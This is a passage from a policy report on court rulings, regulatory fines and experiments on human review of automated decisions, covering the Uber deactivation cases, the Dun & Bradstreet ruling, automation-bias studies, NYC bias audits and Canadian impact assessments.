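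In May 2017 a federal magistrate judge ruled that the teachers' claim that they were denied due process could go to trial. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they received. The teachers' expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, was also unable to reproduce the scores. Teachers had no reliable way to find out whether a pupil's results had been entered wrongly.

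The district also could not easily correct a mistake, because fixing one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for every teacher, which was expensive and could change other teachers' scores. A teacher who proved an error at a hearing would have gained little if the district then declined to recalculate.

The judge wrote that when a public body makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny people due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He did not propose making SAS publish its code, but the district could not use the scores to dismiss people while keeping the code secret. The case settled that October without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while they remained unverifiable. The ruling is influential but does not bind other courts.

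Italian courts dealt with a similar dispute when software assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. According to Biber, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 that the rule behind such software must be fully knowable. Judges and citizens must be able to understand how it decides and what data it uses, though the authority need not publish all the code. That September, a lower court in Rome went further and held that software may only assist officials, however precise it becomes. An authority can satisfy the Council of State's ruling by documenting its rule thoroughly before using it, but the Rome court's ruling requires a person to decide. Because that requirement applies however good the software is, the Rome court's view is close to the strong version of the dignity argument.

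A court can also reject a system without finding a mistake in anybody's case. The Dutch government used SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies, to identify people to investigate for fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, because it revealed too little about the risk model and how it worked. The court left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision.

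### What an explanation must contain

EU law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient, and she spent years trying to learn why.

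The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this duty, because most people could not understand either one. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the outcome. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, can be accurate without revealing the fault in a decision.

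The words "actually applied" probably matter most for record-keeping. A general description in a privacy notice is not enough, nor is a description of the current software if the agency has changed it since the decision. So the company needs its records of the original decision and somebody who can describe them in plain language.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

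Unlike the Houston judge's approach, this one protects the company's use of its system as well as its secrets. The customer may never see the part of the calculation that explains why she was refused, and has to trust an official or judge to understand it. But the company can no longer end the dispute just by claiming a trade secret, and the customer does not first have to prove that something went wrong.

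### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In court, Uber raised a different defence, that people had reviewed its decisions. Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud by drivers, such as repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. It permanently closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber said that after the software flagged a case, two members of its risk team examined it and had to agree before closing the account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, adds that Uber's protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

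The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021. On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding, as Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, reports. For three of the four drivers, it held that the decisions had been solely automated, for several reasons:

- Uber's own privacy statement described deactivating users for fraud as an automated decision.
- Uber's messages to these drivers were general and did not identify what they had done.
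- Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had, as TaxiPoint, a taxi trade news site, reports.
- Nothing showed that anybody had contacted the three drivers or heard their side.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

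The two courts mainly disagreed about evidence. The first accepted a description of how the team worked, while the second wanted proof that the team had worked that way in these cases. Even if the reviewers in Kraków studied every file carefully, Uber could not prove it without notes of what they looked at or a count of the alerts they rejected. A company that relies on human review should probably keep both.

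The drivers also wanted to know how the software worked. In another case in March 2021, a Dutch court had required Ola, a rival company, to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, a requirement that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as a first for the Netherlands. The Court of Appeal built on this ruling and required the companies to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note on the rulings (Metikoš, 2023). Uber and Ola argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court found that refusing all disclosure was neither necessary nor proportionate.

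Metikoš welcomes this but criticises the court for applying the right only to fully automated decisions, since software can shape a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's regulator had taken the broader view in 2020. The criticism is strong because the driver whom Uber interviewed lost the claim for information as well, so a company may owe a person less explanation if it talked to them first.

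In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to provide an explanation in the cases of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It imposed penalties of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, says that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business.

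### The fine of 824,990,000 euros

A separate complaint from French Uber drivers led to the largest penalty so far for automated decisions about workers. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

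In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling them enough about it. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority, CNIL, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes much of this, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

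| Type of deactivation | The AP's finding | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Automated | Usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | Automated | Its policies include human review and a chance to dispute |
| Permanent, for low ratings | Automated | It never automated permanent deactivation |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | Not among the breaches that the CNIL lists | A person always reviewed the case |

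Uber's answer in the last row is the one the Court of Appeal had rejected for three drivers in 2023. The row above it is also in some doubt. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did, though the wording may be the journalist's.

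Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count of 126 covers one year out of five and excludes everyone Uber suspended on suspicion of fraud. The AP has not published a total, so nobody outside Uber and the regulator can judge how small the group was.

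The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover, not by counting drivers. PPC Land puts that turnover at about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine was roughly 1.85 per cent of that amount, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

Uber has appealed the fine, and there was no final judicial decision when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026. According to the notice, Uber has stopped the violations. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines, of €10 million and €290 million. PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were being challenged. The decision shows what the regulator expects, but the courts may still disagree.

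### Whether the person has to come first

The AP wanted a person involved before a suspension. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land. Uber's procedure for disputing suspensions might have been a good defence if a prompt review afterwards had been enough.

Her position follows from the structure of Article 22, which prohibits such decisions unless a contract, a law or the person's consent provides an exception. A later human review is a safeguard for decisions that an exception already allows, and it cannot make any other decision lawful. Since the AP found a breach, it must have concluded that Uber had no valid exception. Letting software switch off the accounts would therefore have been unlawful even if Uber had tested its fraud rules thoroughly and they had been right every time.

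The ruling therefore requires human scrutiny beforehand only where no exception applies. A benefit agency could lawfully automate similar decisions if legislation authorised them and provided suitable safeguards. Under the UK's new rules, a company in Uber's position could probably rely on its legitimate interests if it provided the required safeguards, so the same suspension could be lawful in London but not in Amsterdam.

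The AP's demand is easy to defend for permanent deactivation. There is rarely any hurry to end a driver's livelihood over low ratings, and by Uber's own figure, checking every such case in 2021 would have meant reviewing about one driver every three days. The demand is harder to defend for temporary suspensions, because if a passenger reports an assault, the company should probably block the driver at once and investigate afterwards. But a suspicion that a driver took a detour to inflate a fare can usually wait a day, and the AP's findings concerned fraud and ratings rather than violence.

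Review after a decision also protects only people who know they can ask for it. In an AP survey published in April 2026, almost 40 per cent of people in the Netherlands did not know they had this right, according to PPC Land. But having a person review the case before the decision does not guarantee much either if that review is as hard to verify as the one in Kraków. The AP's 2025 draft guidance therefore requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software, and to use it when they should.

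Other decisions happen too fast for anyone to approve them. The foundation Stichting WIE International argues in *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons against Uber, that the automated system that sets drivers' pay and offers them rides also breaches Article 22. According to Biber, the Court of Appeal had already treated assigning rides and calculating prices as automated decisions. If the foundation wins, Uber would need an exception or a different system, because no employee could approve every match while a passenger waits.

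The foundation commissioned a preliminary estimate of drivers' losses. In the Dutch data, 48 per cent of drivers earned less per hour, and those drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate comes from one side of a dispute, and the average excludes the other drivers, so it does not show whether drivers as a whole earned less.

### Why rulings do not reveal error rates

Three of the four drivers in the deactivation case won, but their success rate can't show how often Uber accused drivers wrongly. The Court of Appeal found that software had made the decisions about those three, but it did not find that they were honest. The driver who lost may also have been innocent. People who sue, like people who appeal, are also unlikely to be typical of everyone affected.

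Judges often deliberately avoid deciding whether a system is accurate. The Houston teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for dismissing anyone. The judge rejected that claim because the US Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools that work only moderately well. The teachers were entitled to check how their scores were calculated, but the scores didn't have to be a good measure of their teaching.

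Rulings like these set minimum duties, and an organisation can meet them and still decide badly. For example, the claimant whose payroll record wrongly showed earnings of 1,040 would have lost her benefit even if the agency had proved that a statute authorised its software, explained the earnings rule clearly and had a qualified official confirm that 1,040 is more than 1,000.

A regulator is better placed than a court to find out how often Uber wrongly suspends drivers, because it can examine the whole system without waiting for individual claims. The AP could, for example, have independent investigators re-examine 300 randomly chosen suspensions. If 30 were unjustified, the error rate would probably lie between about 7 and 14 per cent. Drivers and Uber could then argue about a measured error rate, which can't be calculated from the 126 deactivations or the size of the fine.

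## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

The Dutch regulator wanted a person to review Uber's suspensions before they took effect. That would have protected drivers only if the reviewer could tell a wrong suspension from a right one. Experiments can measure this ability better than court cases, because researchers can show people decisions already known to be right or wrong and count their mistakes.

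Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software too much. It might lead a clerk to approve stopping someone's benefit when the file shows this is wrong, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them are based on the assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's bad outputs. Green argues that most research contradicts this assumption. If so, requiring human oversight does not prevent the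 algorithm's harms, makes a faulty system look safe, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.

Part of the difficulty is that agencies often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check it. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green would require agencies to justify a system in two stages before using it. First, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and gives evidence that any planned human oversight will work. Then the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Similarly, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already need the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Finland's deployment decisions are also public, but the authority approves its own systems.

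Green would still let an algorithm decide largely alone when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. Applying the benefit agency's earnings limit might meet these conditions, but a decision about hardship would not.

### Predicting who would break the terms of release

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports a June 2018 experiment with 554 members of the public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated the chance that each would be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. A randomly chosen group also saw a machine-learning model's estimate. The researchers knew whether each defendant had been arrested or missed a court date.

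Each estimate scored 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. For a defendant who broke no terms, an estimate of 30 per cent scored 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and an estimate of 80 per cent scored 0.36.

| Who made the estimate | Average score | Law-abiding defendants wrongly rated likely to break the terms |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7 per cent |
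| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8 per cent |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1 per cent |

People predicted more accurately when they saw the model's estimates, but still less accurately than the model alone. Fewer than a quarter of those who saw the estimates outperformed it. More confident participants tended to score lower, and participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the 25 defendants they each assessed.

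People also used the model differently depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen measured the model's influence as (t − c)/(r − c), where r is the model's estimate for a defendant, t the average estimate of people who saw it, and c the average estimate of people who did not. An influence of 0 means people ignored the model, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. When the model estimated a higher risk than unaided people did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. A model that an agency had tested for fairness could therefore still lead to unfair decisions once people adjusted its results.

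However, participants had very little to contribute, because they saw only the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and sex. An official who can telephone an employer is in a much better position to add information.

### Which mistakes people notice

For *Bias in the Loop*, a larger and more recent experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table and a figure that "the AI" had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

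How many errors people caught depended heavily on the type:

- They caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two confused digits.
- They caught about 77 per cent of figures that came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the rules defining a valid figure, although those rules were on the screen.

If officials behave like the people in these experiments, a clerk with a payslip would often notice that the agency had recorded wages of 1,040 instead of 940, but would usually miss that the software had counted wages in the wrong month. A legal check before launch is better suited to catching the second kind of error.

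Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, though a larger one would still not make people understand a rule.

Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work led them to reject fewer. They let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Some American agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval when staff overrule an algorithm. This result suggests that such a rule discourages both justified and mistaken overruling. Asking for a short reason whether staff accept or overrule the algorithm would be more neutral.

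In the experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct answers. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured sceptics. At the benefit agency, 98 of every 100 stops are right, so the result does not show that an agency should hire sceptics.

### Cadets with ten seconds to decide

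Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stuck more closely to a machine's suggestion when they had less time. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, put every participant under time pressure. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets then received advice, which could be wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

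A statistical model predicted that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. The young members of the public paid little attention to that information.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77 per cent of the time, and the public only 52 per cent. With two possible answers, the public were barely doing better than chance, which gave them good reason to accept advice. An official who knows benefits law well may therefore resist bad advice better than one who has only had a course on automation bias. Every participant had a time limit, so the experiment cannot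 show how much the limit mattered.

### Professionals who had been warned about bias

Experience in the job does not guarantee good oversight either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

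One group decided unaided. Another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, so they were not simply obeying it. But the advice still changed the results. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women.

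So the choice of model beforehand had a large effect on gender bias, and the warned overseers did not make up for a bad choice. This only partly supports prior scrutiny, because the fair model did not remove bias over nationality. The professionals could still act on their own preferences. In interviews afterwards, some said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the work, calls for moving from individual oversight to a wider system that addresses both human and machine bias.

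### When people improve the result

Green cites several studies in which explanations failed to help people use an algorithm's predictions, or made them trust wrong predictions more. A different kind of explanation did better in a small experiment by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), reported in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or refuse parole in three ways: alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a picture showing how ethnically biased the AI might be. The researchers had adjusted the candidates' records so that criminal history did not differ by race or sex.

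People's decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias when they saw the picture than when they decided alone. But adding the picture to the recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The recommendations were already balanced, so they may account for much of the improvement over deciding alone. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the picture cannot have helped by revealing a real fault. It may simply have reminded people to be careful.

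*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial with real child protection workers. The trial, with a sample of 4,681, gave some workers an algorithm to help them choose which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent. Workers directed investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and the agency's surveillance of Black children decreased. Grimon and Mills also calculated that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. This comparison matters most for automated decisions, but it comes from a model, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone.

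People have also improved on software in recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a gender fairness score, where higher is fairer, of at most 0.699 for an AI's recommended candidates and 0.791 for those recruiters chose from among them. Recruiters also searched more fairly by hand after seeing the recommendations than without seeing them.

These successes do not seem to be typical. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations did better when the person was the stronger partner than when the AI was. If that pattern holds, adding a person will help less as the software gets better, unless the person knows something the software does not.

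### Does a reviewer on appeal do any better?

Green also criticizes review that takes place after a decision. He argues that people have to ask for it, often after the harm is done, and that the reviewer is no better at judging algorithms than anyone else. The first point is hard to dispute, but the second relies on experiments in which people saw advice before a decision. An appeal differs from those experiments in two important ways.

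The claimant can give the reviewer evidence the software never had, such as a payslip showing 940, whereas most of the experiments gave people little or no information beyond what the machine had used.

Wrong decisions are also much more common among appeals than among decisions as a whole. Suppose a reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong decisions she sees, but also 10 per cent of the right ones. The benefit agency could have her check all 100,000 decisions to stop a benefit, or only the 400 that were appealed, half of them by people who should have kept their benefit.

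| | Checking every decision | Hearing appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 100,000 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions reversed | 1,600 | 160 |
| Right decisions reversed | 9,800 | 20 |
| Share of reversals that are justified | 14 per cent | 89 per cent |

The same reviewer can look careless when she checks every decision and reliable when she hears only appeals. In practice, a reviewer who checked every decision would soon learn that the software is usually right and overrule it less, but would then probably miss more of the 2,000 errors. The appeals reviewer makes few mistakes, but 1,840 people still don't get money they were owed. The experiments therefore give more reason to doubt routine approval than to doubt appeals.

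### Judging the case before seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the machine's decision first may look for reasons to agree with it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns of this and calls for experiments that include a blind baseline, in which people judge the same cases without the machine's output. Green cites studies in which people used an algorithm better if they were first asked to commit to a preliminary answer.

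The evidence is mixed. In the pretrial experiment, 58 participants said they had formed their own judgement before considering the model's estimate, and 79 said they had started from the estimate. Both groups scored 0.79 on average. But participants chose their own method and could see the estimate throughout, so the first group's judgements may not have been very independent.

A direct comparison of reviews made with and without automated findings needs the same cases in both. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes such a comparison for AI-generated adverts. Two people reviewed 60 adverts with automated checkers' findings hidden, for comparison with reviews made with the findings visible. The researchers fixed their scoring rules before the first blind review. Two reviewers are too few for general conclusions, and one had taken part in the earlier round, so memory could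 have affected the second set of answers.

Blind review has another advantage, according to research on how survey offices check their coding of people's answers. When checkers can see the previous coding, several may agree because it influenced them all. Beck and colleagues warn that such agreement can make the data look better than they are. Uber's rule that two reviewers had to agree before closing an account would have been weak protection if both had begun with the software's accusation.

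The benefit agency could work this way on live cases, much as in a parallel run. An official would record her own answer before seeing the software's, and look into any difference. In appeals, she already knows that the claimant lost, so the agency could mix in cases where the payment continued and hide the outcome of every case.

The agency could also test whether hiding the software's decision from officials is worth the extra time. It could give two groups of officials files with known errors and show the decision to only one group. If officials catch 50 per cent of errors when they see the decision and 70 per cent when they do not, about 93 files in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

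### Whether people think the decision is fairer

Claimants may prefer to have a person involved even if that person adds little accuracy. Green cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and felt dehumanised when an algorithm evaluated them. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study of consumer lending, cites findings that people initially trust a decision more when a human takes part than when it is fully automated.

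These comparisons leave out the arrangements that matter most for scrutiny before and after a decision. A claimant might be satisfied if a named official had approved the rule, or might care only whether somebody could reverse the result. A survey experiment could separate these attitudes by giving people refusal letters that differ in one sentence, stating that officials wrote the rule, that an official approved it after tests, or that an official will reconsider the case on request. Researchers should also vary whether the decision was correct, since people may object more to losing than to the software.

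Trust can also be misplaced. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean mentioning a human in the loop to make a system look good without showing what the human contributes. If mentioning human approval raises trust whether or not the approval achieves anything, an agency has an easy way to avoid complaints it ought to hear.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Unlike officials, volunteers checking emissions figures have no legal training, no power over anyone's income, and no manager asking why they overruled the system. They also work for only minutes, whereas an official may see thousands of correct decisions before a wrong one, which could make her more expert or less attentive.

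Studies of real officials show both too much trust in automated advice and too little. Green cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Kentucky, a risk assessment recommended releasing 90 per cent of defendants without bail money, but Green and Chen report that the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, and then fell back. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, describes judges who followed another tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though they would presumably have made some of the same decisions without it. The review also cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, so an average can hide good reviewers as well as bad ones.

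Laboratory tasks also usually have a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer who has to protect job applicants from discrimination may not have one, because EU law judges discrimination largely by context. If nobody agrees on the right outcome, it is hard to say that the software misled the overseer. In the case of the woman with back pay, an experiment could test whether an official noticed that the employer had paid late, but not whether the official should have made an exception.

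Green recommends testing oversight on laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, then on the practitioners who will do the work, and monitoring those practitioners after launch. An agency could extend this by occasionally putting files with planted errors among officials' ordinary cases. That would test trained people at their usual pace, with errors as rare as they are in real work. Somebody would have to remove the planted files before any letters went out.

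## Field studies of impact assessments, audits and appeals

Real organisations may not check automated decisions at all, even when a law requires it, whereas in an experiment somebody always does. Researchers and auditors have looked for evidence of scrutiny before decisions are made in Canada's impact assessments, New York's audits of hiring tools and British recruitment. Evidence about review after decisions comes mainly from online platforms, which must publish figures in the EU on the complaints they receive.

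### Canada's published assessments

Canada's federal departments must publish an impact assessment before they use software to make or assist decisions. Compliance started slowly. Soon after the rule appeared, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper's finding that the government had only one assessment on file, from the Treasury Board, which issued the rule. By December 2023, the immigration department (IRCC) alone had published seven, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a question from parliament.

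World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, which draws on interviews with people who know the process, reports that nearly half of all published assessments concern that department's systems. If the two counts date from around the same time, the whole federal government had published only about 15 assessments. That number is hard to judge without knowing how many systems needed an assessment, though it sounds low.

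IT departments often ran the early assessments, and their staff may know little about law or social effects. The interviewees thought the assessments improved when lawyers and subject specialists joined in. This is plausible, since a programmer assessing the benefit agency's software might not think to ask which month back pay belongs to.

Departments still score their own projects. Research Money reports criticism that a questionnaire is a limited way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. But departments can't lower a project's risk level by promising safeguards, because only a new assessment with updated information changes the level, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. A draft government review, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, also lists timing as a challenge. If a department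 publishes its assessment after launch, outsiders can't object while the design is still easy to change.

Evidence that an assessment changed a Canadian system is scarce, but published documents are unlikely to show such changes. If a team drops a dubious data source while filling in the questionnaire, it will publish an assessment of the improved design. If it abandons the project, it may publish nothing. The public record could miss the cases in which the assessment did the most good. To find them, researchers would need to read drafts or interview teams whose projects never launched.

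### Bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools no more than a year before using them. Employers must also publish the results and notify candidates. The law also covers tools that only recommend candidates to a person, so evidence about its effects is not limited to fully automated decisions.

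The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex category, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A tool that selected people at random would score close to 1, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't mean that the tool finds suitable people.

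Few employers published audits or notices to candidates. The same paper cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. By September 2024 about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

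The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, because employers judge this for themselves. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the law by insisting that its recruiters make up their own minds. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the law.

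The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common threshold in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose tool scored 0.5 also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply to it and publish no audit.

Even a published audit may not cover the recruiter's decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process. A tool could give men and women similar scores while the recruiter who uses those scores prefers men.

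In December 2025 the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, reported on how the city enforced its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one. The city struggled most when an employer disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Even skilled officials will have this problem if they look for missing audits on company websites, because they cannot tell an employer that hides its tool from one that has none.

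### Recruiters who thought they were deciding

The British employers who did not realise they were automating recruitment decisions usually said that a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, managers often seemed unlikely to review the low scorers.

The regulator describes an employer whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she reads the green candidates' files and looks at some of the amber ones. She glances at each red file before clicking the button to reject the candidate, so the software has decided those cases.

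So in the same recruitment round, a person can decide to accept one applicant while software alone rejects another. The rejected applicant may be worse off than if everybody admitted the process was automated. The employer believes a person decided, so it has no reason to offer her the explanation and human review that the law requires for automated decisions.

The ICO's discussions with 30 employers can't show how common this is across the country. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. An employer could test its own process cheaply by counting how many red files managers opened, how long they kept them open, and how many of those candidates they put through. If managers rejected 2,000 red candidates in a row without opening a file, retraining them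 is unlikely to help much.

### Why so few organisations complied

In all three countries, organisations largely decide for themselves whether a duty applies or how strict it should be. New York City's own government has a similar problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors flagged the city's reliance on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

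The New York audit suggests that weak inspection matters at least as much as vague scope, which gives organisations an excuse. State auditors applied the same imprecise law as the city and found many more potential breaches. But nobody can inspect a tool they don't know about, so the city could ask the companies that sell hiring software for lists of their customers. Those lists would also show how many employers ought to have an audit.

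Some evidence suggests that these duties change behaviour even without enforcement. Columbia News Service found that New York's law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether. This could be an improvement if the software was biased, but employers may equally have dropped decent software to avoid paperwork or bad publicity, and gone back to recruiters whose bias nobody measures. The example shows that a duty to publish can stop organisations from using a system, but not that audits identify which systems should be stopped.

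### Content removed without a person

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced the largest body of evidence on reviewing decisions after they are made. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user reasons and a free way to complain, and it must not let software alone decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body.

Software makes most of the original decisions on some platforms. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. On Facebook, software removed 19.3 million of the 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items taken down in the EU in the first half of 2025, or 81 per cent, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software handled 99 per cent of spam removals but 11 per cent of removals for violence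 and incitement, where context presumably matters more.

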